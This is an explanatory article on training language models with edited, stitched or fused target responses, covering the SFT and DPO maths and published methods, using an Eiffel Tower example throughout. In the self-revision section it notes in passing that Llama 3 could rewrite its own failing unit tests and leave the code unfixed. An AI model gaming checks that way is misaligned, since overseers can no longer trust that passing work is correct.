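# Training on stitched or edited ideal responses the policy never produced

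## Constructed responses and how models are trained on them

After a large language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later stage, post-training, relies largely on example responses. Most of these come whole from a single source. They are written by a person, generated by another model, or generated by the model being trained and picked from a batch by a judge. Developers can also construct a response by correcting one of the model's own answers, joining the good parts of several answers, or having a model merge several answers into a better one. The result is a constructed target, a response used in training that the model being trained never generated as a whole.

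Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was finished and how tall it is, and a model gives two answers. Sample A reads, "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899. It was ten years late for its fair. It is 330 metres tall." Sample B reads, "It was finished in 1889, in time for the World's Fair. It is 230 metres tall." The tower was finished in 1889, the year of the fair, and is 330 metres tall. Sample A has the right height but the wrong date, and its false claim that the tower was late follows from that date. Sample B has the right date, but its height is 100 metres too low. Together, the two samples contain every fact a good answer needs.

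### The policy and imitation training

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The next-token probabilities determine how likely the model is to produce each possible response to the prompt. This distribution over responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Sampling from the policy means letting the model generate a response in the ordinary way.

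The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5. If one of those tokens is replaced with one of probability 0.001, that token alone contributes −6.9, about two thirds as much as the other 99 together. The swap can also change the probability of every later token, even where the wording stays the same, because those tokens now follow different text. For example, "It was ten years late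 for its fair" becomes an odd sentence if the date before it is changed from 1899 to 1889.

Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the log-probability of a given target. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the same sum with the sign reversed:

L(SFT) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt so that only the response's tokens count. The formula has no term for where the target came from, so developers compute the loss the same way for a sampled answer and a stitched one. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the target's preceding text, even if it would have written something different. If somebody corrects only the date in Sample A and trains on the result, the policy learns to write 1889 and, with equal weight, to add that the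 tower was ten years late.

### Preference pairs and DPO

SFT needs one response per prompt, while preference training uses a pair, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the starting model generates both responses and people label the better one. Earlier methods then trained a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and used its scores to train the policy with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both steps and trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

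The derivation begins with the goal of the older procedure: maximise the reward r(x, y), minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model, π₀ below, is a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

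Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model, reweighted towards responses with high reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is expensive to estimate, since it sums over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by assuming the Bradley–Terry model of preference. In that model, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, where σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, what remains is

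m = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

L(DPO) = −log σ(β m)

The margin m is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. A larger value of the parameter β penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily, which keeps the policy closer to it. Meta used a β of 0.1 for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

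The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then moves the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −42, and that of the rejected response from −41 to −50. The margin is now 7, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.40, but the chosen response has become about seven times less likely. The DPO update contains one term that pushes the chosen response up and another that pushes the rejected response down, but both act on the same parameters, and their sum can lower both probabilities. Lambert reports that this often happens in practice. A fall in the probability of the chosen response while the margin grows is called likelihood displacement, and it is a problem when that response was built by hand for the policy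 to learn.

Reinforcement learning now makes up most of post-training at many laboratories. Lambert considers DPO slightly weaker than reinforcement learning for preference data, but still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO and related methods.

### Two meanings of "on-policy"

Researchers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" in two senses to describe whether a training response suits the policy. A constructed target can be on-policy in one sense and off-policy in the other.

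One use of the term "off-policy" concerns where the data came from. In reinforcement learning, data are strictly on-policy only if the current policy has just sampled them. Work on preference training defines the term more loosely. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) also count samples from the SFT model that preference training started from as on-policy, and they call everything else off-policy. By that standard, every constructed target is off-policy, even one that differs from a sample by a comma.

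The other usage concerns likelihood. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold, whoever wrote it, so a lightly edited answer may well qualify. But no single threshold can work for all lengths. The 100-token response above, with every token at 0.9, has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and an ordinary page of text has a far lower one. It makes more sense to treat likelihood as a matter of degree and compare responses of similar length.

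From here on, "on-policy" means likely under the policy and "off-policy" means unlikely under it. Where origin is the point, the word is "sampled".

Experiments often vary a response's origin and its likelihood under the policy together. Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, once on its own samples and once on responses from other models. Training on its own samples gave higher win rates on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but lower ones on creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). The two sets of responses differed in origin, in likelihood and surely in content too, so we can't tell which difference caused these results. Preference pairs can also be useful without being sampled from the policy. Lambert describes two 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen responses from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected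 ones from a very small one, on the theory that the difference within a pair matters more than which models wrote it.

### Editing, stitching and fusing

An edited target starts from one sampled response, and a person or a model changes parts of it. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators ranked two responses and then improved the preferred one, either by rewriting it or by prompting the model with feedback. Some prompts therefore had three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. People can also mark only the faults and leave the wording to the model, as in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). A full edit of Sample A would give: "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889. It was ready in time for its fair. It is 330 metres tall." If an editor corrects only the date, the second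 sentence stays false, and the correct date beside it may make the error look more credible.

A stitched target copies segments of several samples and places them one after another. Joining the opening of Sample B to the last sentence of Sample A gives "It was finished in 1889, in time for the World's Fair. It is 330 metres tall." Every word comes from the policy and the answer is correct, but neither sample contained it. A join is the place where text from one source meets text from another. This join causes no trouble because the height does not depend on the date. If the stitcher had also kept Sample A's second sentence, the target would have contradicted itself by saying that the tower was finished both in time for the fair and ten years too late for it.

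He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, used a method close to stitching on models that describe images. They split sampled responses into small claims, grouped the claims by topic, and queried the model again about each topic to get alternatives. They then swapped the best-scoring claims into one of the responses. Because substitution alone can produce awkward text, they had the model rewrite the response around the new claims, which brings the method closer to fusing.

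A fused target is new text that a model writes from several samples, for instance "Completed in 1889 for the World's Fair, the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall." In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) give a language model the prompt and a pool of candidate answers, and tell it to combine the best parts and discard the worst. For their training data, the pool came from five different models, so a fused target may not contain any phrase from the policy. Fused text has no visible joins, but there is also no record of which words came from which sample.

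Real methods straddle these categories, so it helps to also describe a constructed target by who supplied the new words, how much of the response changed, and how training uses the result. A human expert, a stronger model and the policy itself differ in what they get right and how they phrase it. Correcting a year leaves nearly every token as the policy sampled it, while a fused answer may leave none in place. Training can teach the policy to copy the constructed answer through SFT, or to prefer it as the chosen response in a pair. The constructed answer can also go into the prompt only as a guide, in which case the policy generates its own answer and training uses that one instead.

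### Why selection is not enough

Constructing a response takes more work than sampling several and keeping the best, which is common practice. Llama 3's developers typically sampled 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, used a reward model to select one, and ran SFT on the selected outputs, a technique called rejection sampling. Best-of-N applies the same selection when a user asks a question, without any training. Its final answer can only be as good as the best candidate, as Khairi and colleagues point out, and neither Sample A nor Sample B is good.

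A preference pair made of the two samples has the same defect. DPO favours 230 metres over 330 if the judge marks Sample B as chosen, and 1899 over 1889 if it marks Sample A. Such pairs are common. CH-Wang and colleagues say that one sampled response rarely beats another in every respect, and Yang and colleagues say that both may contain hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

Sampling more whole responses helps, but slowly. If a response makes ten independent claims and the policy gets each one right half the time, only one response in 1,024 is entirely correct, on average. A batch of five then contains a fully correct response about 0.5% of the time. If a judge who never errs instead picks the best version of each claim from the same five samples, all ten claims are right about 73% of the time. He et al. resample topic by topic because resampling whole responses requires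 every claim to be right at once. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because real judges make mistakes and claims can depend on each other, as the year 1899 and the ten-year delay do.

Khairi and colleagues tested the ceiling in machine translation. They took five samples from Cohere's model Command A and picked the one that scored highest against a human reference translation, a choice no selector could make in real use. They then had Command A fuse the same five samples. The fused translation beat the best sample in German, Russian and Chinese, but not in the other seven languages. The gain in Chinese was 0.8 points on an automatic quality metric. Command A did both the sampling and the fusing, so a stronger outside model cannot explain the gains.

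Recombination also fails when every sample contains the same error. If the policy had given 1899 in every sample, selecting or stitching could not have produced 1889. An editor who knows the date would have to write it in, and the correction would be a token that the policy almost never generates at that point.

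## How people and models edit responses into training targets

Developers and researchers have tried four ways of editing responses: a person corrects the text directly, a person marks faults for a model to fix, the model that wrote the answer revises it, or users tidy up a draft before sending it. The policy may then learn to imitate the corrected answer, or developers may use the answer to train a reward model or a separate editing model instead.

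### Correcting the text directly

The simplest procedure is to correct a draft response to a prompt. Meta's annotators did this for Llama 3 in 2024, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes training the reward model on their rankings, which placed edited responses above chosen ones and chosen ones above rejected ones. The reward model also selected the samples for SFT, so an annotator's correction could influence the policy indirectly. If annotators kept replacing wrong dates with right ones, the reward model could learn to score right dates higher and then select samples that had them. Selection only works if the policy sometimes gets the date right by itself.

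When Llama 3 calls a search engine or runs Python code, one reply can involve several messages, and Meta's annotators judged these one at a time. They compared two candidate messages and picked the better one, or edited one if both had major problems. The dialogue then continued from the chosen or edited message. This avoids the problem in Sample A, where one error led to another, because the model continues from text that someone has already corrected. Annotators could not edit what the tools returned, so the model always learned from real tool outputs.

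For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of feedback and edits, NVIDIA had one group of people write feedback on responses and another group edit the responses in light of that feedback and summarize the changes. Editors did not act on every comment, so NVIDIA had Llama 3.3 70B compare each summary with the feedback to exclude comments that had played no part in the edit. The resulting examples train a model to turn a prompt, a draft and feedback into an edited response. A second set pairs good edits with unsatisfactory responses, half of which are bad edits and half unchanged copies of the draft. The copies presumably discourage the model from leaving drafts unchanged. The trained editor is meant to improve answers at the time of use.

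Direct editing takes skilled people a lot of time. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, averaging 205 words each. The writers could select any span, rewrite or delete it, and label the fault with one of seven categories, such as cliché or awkward word choice. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours and paid $100, or about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph.

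### Marking faults for a model to fix

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that direct editing is mentally taxing and hard to scale. In their procedure, annotators only highlight the spans they like or dislike and explain why. The model that wrote the draft then uses these comments to revise it, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. Each step produces a complete response. An automatic check measures how much the text changed, and if a step changes too much, the model redoes the sequence.

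A person's marks are useful only if they point to faults the model would miss. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* tested this on two sets of 100 paragraphs. In one set, a model rewrote the spans that a writer had marked. In the other, it found the faults itself and then rewrote them. The prompts for both sets included examples of the writers' own rewrites. Twelve of the writers then ranked each model-edited paragraph against the unedited original and a version edited by a writer, with 1 as best and 3 as worst. The model-edited versions had an average rank of 1.99 whether a writer or the model had found the faults. The two sets contained different paragraphs, so the test could have missed a small benefit from human marking. Still, the result suggests that the models' weakness was in rewriting.

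The models were decent at simplifying ornate sentences but poor at adding detail. One draft said a woman's irritation had turned into a strange calm. The writer added the woman's thought that the noise meant somebody else was awake too. The model kept the sentence and added a thumping sound that lulled her into a trance.

I would not extend this result to factual errors. A model can probably identify a cliché without help, but it may not detect that the date 1899 is wrong. Marking the date gives the model new information, but it still has to supply the correct year, 1889. If it can't, it may replace one wrong date with another.

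### Letting the model revise its own answer

Anthropic used self-revision in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make a model less harmful without human labels for harmfulness. It began with a model trained only to be helpful and with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt.
2. It receives an instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer, and writes a critique.
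3. It receives a second instruction to remove the harmful content, and writes a revision.
4. Software places the revision directly after the original prompt, as if it had been the first answer.

The result has the same format as the original exchange, so it can be critiqued and revised again. Anthropic ran four rounds, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each to guide the critique and revision. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends a fictitious app. The revision replaces that whole answer with a statement that getting in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, so it is an edited target only in a loose sense.

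Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 revisions for about 183,000 prompts. To preserve helpfulness, Anthropic also included about 271,000 ordinary samples from the helpful model. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful one, but also less helpful. It then became the starting point for reinforcement learning.

In *Constitutional AI*, the first revision removed most of the harmful content. Further revisions kept raising a preference model's harmlessness scores, but helpfulness scores fell. The paper cautions that preference model scores become less reliable at high values. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. These models seem able to follow an instruction to remove harmful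 content without a correct diagnosis of what is wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar loop for closed-domain hallucinations, where a model adds things that aren't in the text it is supposed to rely on. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer and rewrote the answer without them. It then checked the rewrite for hallucinations. If it found none, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a comparison pair. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times. OpenAI added the pairs to the training data for the reward model that scored GPT-4's answers during reinforcement learning.

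In this loop, GPT-4 wrote, checked and edited the answers. Any invented detail it missed stayed in the preferred answer. If it flagged a true statement by mistake, the rewrite would drop that statement and the reward model would learn to favour leaving it out. OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. Those measures also included comparisons based on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, so the contribution of the rewrites is unknown.

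An outside check can catch errors that the model misses. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own generated programming data did not improve the model and could even make it worse. Meta therefore ran the generated code through automatic error checks, including unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. If a solution failed, the model received the error messages and revised it. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. However, Llama 3 wrote the unit tests itself, and after a failure it could change the tests instead of fixing the code.

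Meta filtered its programming data with a model as judge, keeping only responses with a perfect score for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised responses to some of those prompts until they passed. I think one of the better practical arguments for editing is that it can keep prompts that selection would discard because every response to them is flawed.

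The Chinese company DeepSeek combined human and model editing for its reasoning model R1. It started with reasoning traces from R1-Zero, an earlier model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled several traces for each of thousands of prompts and kept only those that were readable and reached the right answer. People rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style, a language model restyled more traces using those rewrites as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek's V3 model also translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question and wrote a clean solution from each trace. DeepSeek instructed V3 not to add new reasoning steps to the solution or try to solve the problem itself.

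The filter had already checked the answers, so the editors' job was to improve the presentation. The edited traces gave R1 its first training in readable reasoning, before further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later built a much larger set of about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling and filtering, discarding traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs. By then the policy had presumably learned enough of the desired style for selection to work. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that raw reasoning may have potential that people wouldn't think to look for. An editor who makes such a trace sound more human could remove something useful without noticing.

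### Keeping the edits that users make

People who use a model to draft emails or code often edit the draft before using it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn from logs of these edits. Each entry contains the context, the model's response and the user's edited version. The context may include the request, the existing document and details such as the user's calendar. If the user changes nothing, the entry counts as an empty edit.

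A draft and its edited version can be used for training in three ways. The edited version can be a target for SFT, or the chosen response in a preference pair with the draft as the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can also train the model to reduce the amount of editing its drafts need. Misra and colleagues measure this amount by edit distance, the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the edited version.

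Developers don't pay for these edits, and users have a reason to get them right because they need the result. But users also have a reason to stop early. Someone might fix the one embarrassing sentence in an email and send it, even though the email still isn't ideal. Misra and colleagues point out that imitating a partly improved response can teach the policy to write mediocre ones. A preference pair requires less, since the edited version only has to be better than the draft. Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, so their experiments don't show how carefully real people edit.

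Edit logs can also be misread. A user might leave a draft unedited because it was excellent or because they gave up on it. Edit distance is a crude measure of quality, because changing "can" to "cannot" adds only three letters but reverses the meaning, while a change of tone may involve editing every sentence. And if a user adds a colleague's name that isn't in the context, a model trained on the edited draft learns to make up names.

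Chat users rarely edit answers, but they do complain about them. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used these complaints to build preference pairs from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of some 149,000 conversations, then summarized what the user wanted, such as shorter and more direct answers. In one version of the dataset, the rejected response was the answer the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen response with the summary as its instructions. In another, the model being trained wrote both responses and saw the summary only when writing the chosen one.

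The chosen responses are new answers written to address a complaint, so no user approved them. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 500 pairs, using the summarized preferences as a checklist. The chosen responses that GPT-4 had written won more than 70% of the time, while those from smaller models won about half the time. GPT-4 may have favoured its own writing, a bias that Shi and colleagues note in model judges. They discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed the check.

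### Small edits and the pull of the draft

Developers can tell an editor to change as little as possible or to rewrite freely. A small edit preserves what was already right, leaves most of the text as the policy wrote it, and is easy to check because a reviewer only has to read the changes. In a preference pair, it also isolates the error. If two answers are identical except that one gives the date as 1899 and the other as 1889, the date is the only possible reason to prefer one of them. If a free rewrite changes the date, the tone and the length, the policy may learn to write longer answers and still get the date wrong.

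But an instruction to change little can stop an editor from finishing the repair. In Sample A, a strict limit could allow the new date but not the change that the next sentence then needs. For this reason, CH-Wang and colleagues let the model edit beyond the marked span where the fix requires it. They still suspect that some intermediate versions are worse than the draft, because the half-edited text is inconsistent in style or purpose. Small edits also work poorly when an answer has the wrong structure. Word changes alone would not have turned the wifi instructions in Anthropic's example into a sensible refusal.

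An editor who is free to change anything still starts from someone else's choices about what to mention and in what order. The professional writers could change as much as they liked, but 74% of their edits were replacements, 18% were deletions, and 8% were substantive insertions. Of the edits that were not deletions, 70% kept the original meaning by an automatic measure, though *Can AI writing be salvaged?* notes that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. This pattern would appear if the drafts anchored the writers, but also if the drafts were sound in outline and only needed better sentences. The interface was also built around selecting spans, which encourages local changes. A comparison with text written from scratch would help to separate these explanations. The prompts came from published paragraphs by human authors, which could have served as a rough comparison, but the ranking did not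 include them.

Even with anchoring, the editors worked differently. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. All three objected to a line in which numbers glared at the narrator like a riddle. One cut it, another reduced it to a plain statement, and the third wrote a new image. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* treats this variety as an advantage because it keeps edited prose from all sounding alike. The variety also means that a developer's choice of editors partly determines what the policy learns.

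### Whether human editing still improves strong models' answers

The writers improved the drafts, at least by their colleagues' standards. Across 600 rankings, the version edited by a writer came first 65% of the time, with an average rank of 1.5. The unedited version came last 60% of the time, with an average of 2.5. The judges did not know which version was which and had not seen or edited the paragraphs before. However, they came from the same group as the editors and had similar training, so they probably shared many ideas about good prose, and other readers might care less about the differences. The study also left fine-tuning on the edits to later work, so it can't show that a policy would learn to write better from them.

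All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The study gives some reason to expect editing to help less as drafts improve. Paragraphs that the writers rated 2 out of 10 received about ten edits on average, while those rated 10 received between two and three. Better drafts had fewer awkward phrases and clichés, but they received about as many edits for needless explanation and missing detail. If that pattern holds for newer models, a good editor would still have work to do, but it would shift from fixing phrases to deciding what to cut and add.

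An editor also has more chances to make a strong draft worse. The bad edits in *HelpSteer3* show that editing does not always improve a response, and a developer who automatically ranks the edited version first will train on some mistakes. The risk is greatest where the model is more likely than the editor to be right. In mathematics and programming, answer checks and tests are often more reliable than a hurried annotator for judging correctness, and in DeepSeek's case people mostly improved readability. I expect human editing to remain useful longest where the editor has information the model can't have, such as what a particular client wants or what happened last week.

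## Joining parts of several samples, and what happens to coherence

If the policy has answered the same prompt several times, an editor may be able to take what one sample lacks from another instead of writing it. For example, Sample A might have the right height for the Eiffel Tower and Sample B the right date. But the policy wrote each part to follow different text, so a sentence that works in its original place can be confusing or false in a new one.

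### Selecting, copying and fusing

With a scorer S, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring whole sample:

y* = argmax S(x, yᵢ), for i = 1 … N

Copying builds a response from segments of several samples. Software or a model cuts every sample into segments, which may be sentences, reasoning steps or single claims, and groups those that serve the same purpose. A judge scores the segments in each group, and the stitcher joins the best one from each group in order. With five samples of three segments each, selecting a whole sample allows 5 possible responses, while copying segments allows 5³ = 125. The policy never wrote the other 120 as a whole, and scoring segments separately doesn't test whether the chosen ones are consistent with each other.

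In fusing, a language model F does all of this in one step:

y = F(x, y₁ … y_N)

The fuser can combine samples without anyone having to cut or score them explicitly. It can adjust the wording so that the parts fit, but it can also add claims that no sample contained.

Many systems mix these approaches. *LLM-Blender* (2023) ranks the candidates and passes the top few to a small model trained to merge them. *SCE* (2025) prompts a language model to merge the candidates that are most consistent with the rest. For fusing research ideas, *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) picks one candidate as a host, which sets the central question. It adds a component from another candidate only if the component fixes a recorded weakness or improves the plan for testing the idea. Using a host gives the result a single line of thought that the added parts must fit.

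The first merged text usually needs repair. The research-idea system sends its fused draft back to an evaluator because the draft may contain redundant or incompatible parts. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) aligns several samples and merges them, then prompts a model to fix errors that make the text incoherent and remove redundant information. If only a fragment of a sentence is left, the model has to abstain.

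### Why two answers share no state

Stitching is familiar in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Suppose one robot in the record goes quickly from the entrance of a maze to its central hall and then gets lost. Another wanders for a long time, reaches the same hall, and walks straight to the exit. Joining the first robot's path to the hall with the second robot's path out of it makes a good route that neither robot took. This works because the two robots shared a state, meaning everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. The exit is the same distance from the hall whichever way a robot came in.

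For a language model, the state before token t is the prompt and every token so far:

sₜ = (x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Two samples share states only up to the first token on which they differ. After that, their prefixes always differ, so they can never reach the same state again, even if both go on to use identical sentences. The possible responses form a tree whose branches never rejoin, whereas different routes through a maze can lead to the same place. Samples A and B begin with different words, so the only state they share is the prompt.

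Stitching text therefore relies on the approximation that two different prefixes are equivalent for the next segment. This is nearly true for the tower's height, but not for the sentence about the delay, which depends on the date. A stitcher has to guess what each segment depends on. A judge's score for a segment in its original place doesn't show whether the segment fits its new one, because the judge read it after a different prefix.

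The policy can avoid the second half of the problem by generating its own continuation from a corrected prefix, as Llama 3 did after annotators edited a message. The continuation is then an ordinary sample from the policy given that prefix. But the policy may not produce the good segment that the stitcher wanted to keep.

### Replacing claims in image descriptions

He, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the full steps of their claim-swapping method, topic-level preference overwriting (TPO), in *A Topic-level Self-Correctional Approach to Mitigate Hallucinations in MLLMs*, an earlier version of their paper on reward gaps. The policy was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, and Llama 3 did much of the text processing.

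1. The policy describes an image ten times, and Llama 3 breaks each description into self-contained factual sentences.
2. Llama 3 turns each claim into a question, such as what time a clock shows. The policy answers these questions, which gives further versions of each claim.
3. The software groups two claims under one topic if Llama 3 judges that they concern the same topic and if they match similar regions of the image.
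4. Llama 3 turns each claim into a yes-or-no question for a judge model. The claim's score is the judge's probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering no.
5. The policy rewrites one of its original descriptions to agree with the best-scoring claims, changing as little as possible. It makes a second version from the worst-scoring claims, and the two versions form a preference pair for DPO.

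Making the claims self-contained prevents one kind of bad join. "It is 330 metres tall" would become "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall", which makes sense anywhere.

Before training, 53.6% of LLaVA's responses on the Object HalBench test mentioned objects that weren't in the image. After DPO on TPO pairs, the figure fell to 5.8% when LLaVA had judged its own claims and to 4.0% when a larger model had judged them. The trained model answers in one go with no recombination, so the gain comes from training.

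Some of that gain would have come from any sensible preference pairs. In a set of smaller experiments, He and colleagues varied one part of the procedure at a time. Training on pairs of whole, unedited responses ranked by the judge reduced hallucinated responses to 9.7%. Overwriting claims without having the policy fit them into the description reduced them to 8.0%, and the full method reduced them to 5.9%. A little over half of the full method's advantage over ranking whole responses came from the smoother joins. On Amber, another hallucination test, accuracy was about the same without smoothing (82.2%) as with it (82.1%).

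Recombination could also do worse than selection. The trained model hallucinated in 13.4% of responses when the software grouped claims by text alone, and in 13.0% when it grouped them by image region alone. A loose grouping can overwrite a claim about one object with a claim about another. The rate was also high, at 12.6%, when the claims came only from the original descriptions and the policy answered no extra questions. He and colleagues report these figures in separate comparisons, but the full method scores 5.9% in each, so the setups seem to match. If so, stitching samples together did not by itself beat choosing between them. TPO's advantage came from narrow questions, which the policy answered more accurately than it described whole scenes.

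The rewriting didn't remove every bad join. One preferred description of a ski slope mentions other people nearby, "further emphasizing the popularity of winter sports", although nothing before it does so. Another, of a kitchen, omits the dishwasher, refrigerator and toaster that the original mentioned. Shorter descriptions have fewer chances to be wrong, so part of the fall in hallucination could come from saying less. The trained model does not seem to have become unhelpful, though. Its score on a general test of conversation, description and reasoning rose from 59.7 to 73.7, with LLaVA as its own judge.

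### Fusing answers at inference

Khairi and colleagues used one prompt for every task in their fusing method, Fusion-of-N. The prompt has the fuser compare the samples before writing. In preliminary tests, the instruction to discard the worst parts proved important.

Much of a fused answer is copied from the samples. When all five samples came from one model, string matching traced more than 80% of the fused text to them. The method counts matches character by character, so short coincidental matches may inflate that share. Even so, the fuser often seems to stitch parts of the samples together and add some connecting words.

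With five samples from Command A, fused answers to open-ended prompts beat Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than selected answers did in 9 of 11 languages. Replacing a 27-billion-parameter fuser with a 111-billion-parameter one raised the win rate by 5.5 points, and small models were more useful for rating whole answers than for fusing them. On school mathematics, selection did slightly better than fusion in six of seven languages.

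Training a fuser can help with mathematics. In *CoT-based Synthesizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to analyse several attempts at a problem and then write a solution. On 500 competition problems, applying this model to GPT-4o's attempts raised accuracy from 62.5% for a single attempt to 72.8%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote. To build the training data, they had a 70-billion-parameter model write many analyses and solutions, and kept those that reached the known answer. If all the attempts were wrong, the larger model received that information and looked for usable steps among the errors.

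The written analysis was important. Zhang and colleagues also tested a fuser trained to give the reference answer without analysing the attempts first. Averaged over seven policies, it scored 52.2% on the same problems, compared with 55.2% for a single attempt and 62.6% for their own fuser, which writes the analysis first.

A fuser can be right when every sample is wrong, but this seems rare. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), which uses fused answers as references for rewarding the policy, it happened on about 1% of questions. Most of the benefit on questions with definite answers must therefore come from those that at least one sample got right.

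*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models, also compared fusing samples at inference with selecting among them. With four samples, fusing recovered about 40% of the headroom, while selection by a reward model recovered about 15%. Headroom here is presumably the gap between an ordinary sample and the best result available from the four.

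In all these cases the policy stays the same, and each answer requires several samples plus a fusion step. Training on fused answers is meant to get the benefit from a single response, but it also teaches the policy some small flaws in those answers. For example, Chen and colleagues describe fusers that mention the candidates in their output. A reader can ignore a remark like "both responses agree that the tower was finished in 1889", but a policy trained to imitate it would learn to cite responses that no user has seen. The fuser in *CoT-based Synthesizer* discusses the candidates by design, so a developer would have to remove that discussion before using its answers as targets. Khairi and colleagues have the fuser put its comparison and its final answer in separate fields, which makes the comparison easy to remove, though references to the candidates inside the answer itself need a further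 check.

### Training on fused answers

Khairi and colleagues tested fused answers as SFT targets. They took 10,000 prompts, translated them into nine other languages, and collected an answer to each prompt from each of five teacher models. A reward model selected the best of the five answers for one version of the dataset, and Command A fused all five for the other. They then trained the same starting model on each version.

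| Test | Starting model | Trained on selected answers | Trained on fused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompts, 111B (win rate) | 22.8 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Translation, 111B (quality score) | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Geography questions, 111B (accuracy) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Open-ended prompts, 7B (win rate) | – | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Translation, 7B (quality score) | – | 75.6 | 76.4 |

Sizes are in billions of parameters. The larger model's win rates are against Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller model's are against the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can't be compared across sizes. On school mathematics, which is not in the table, the larger model scored about 1.2 points lower with fused targets than with selected ones.

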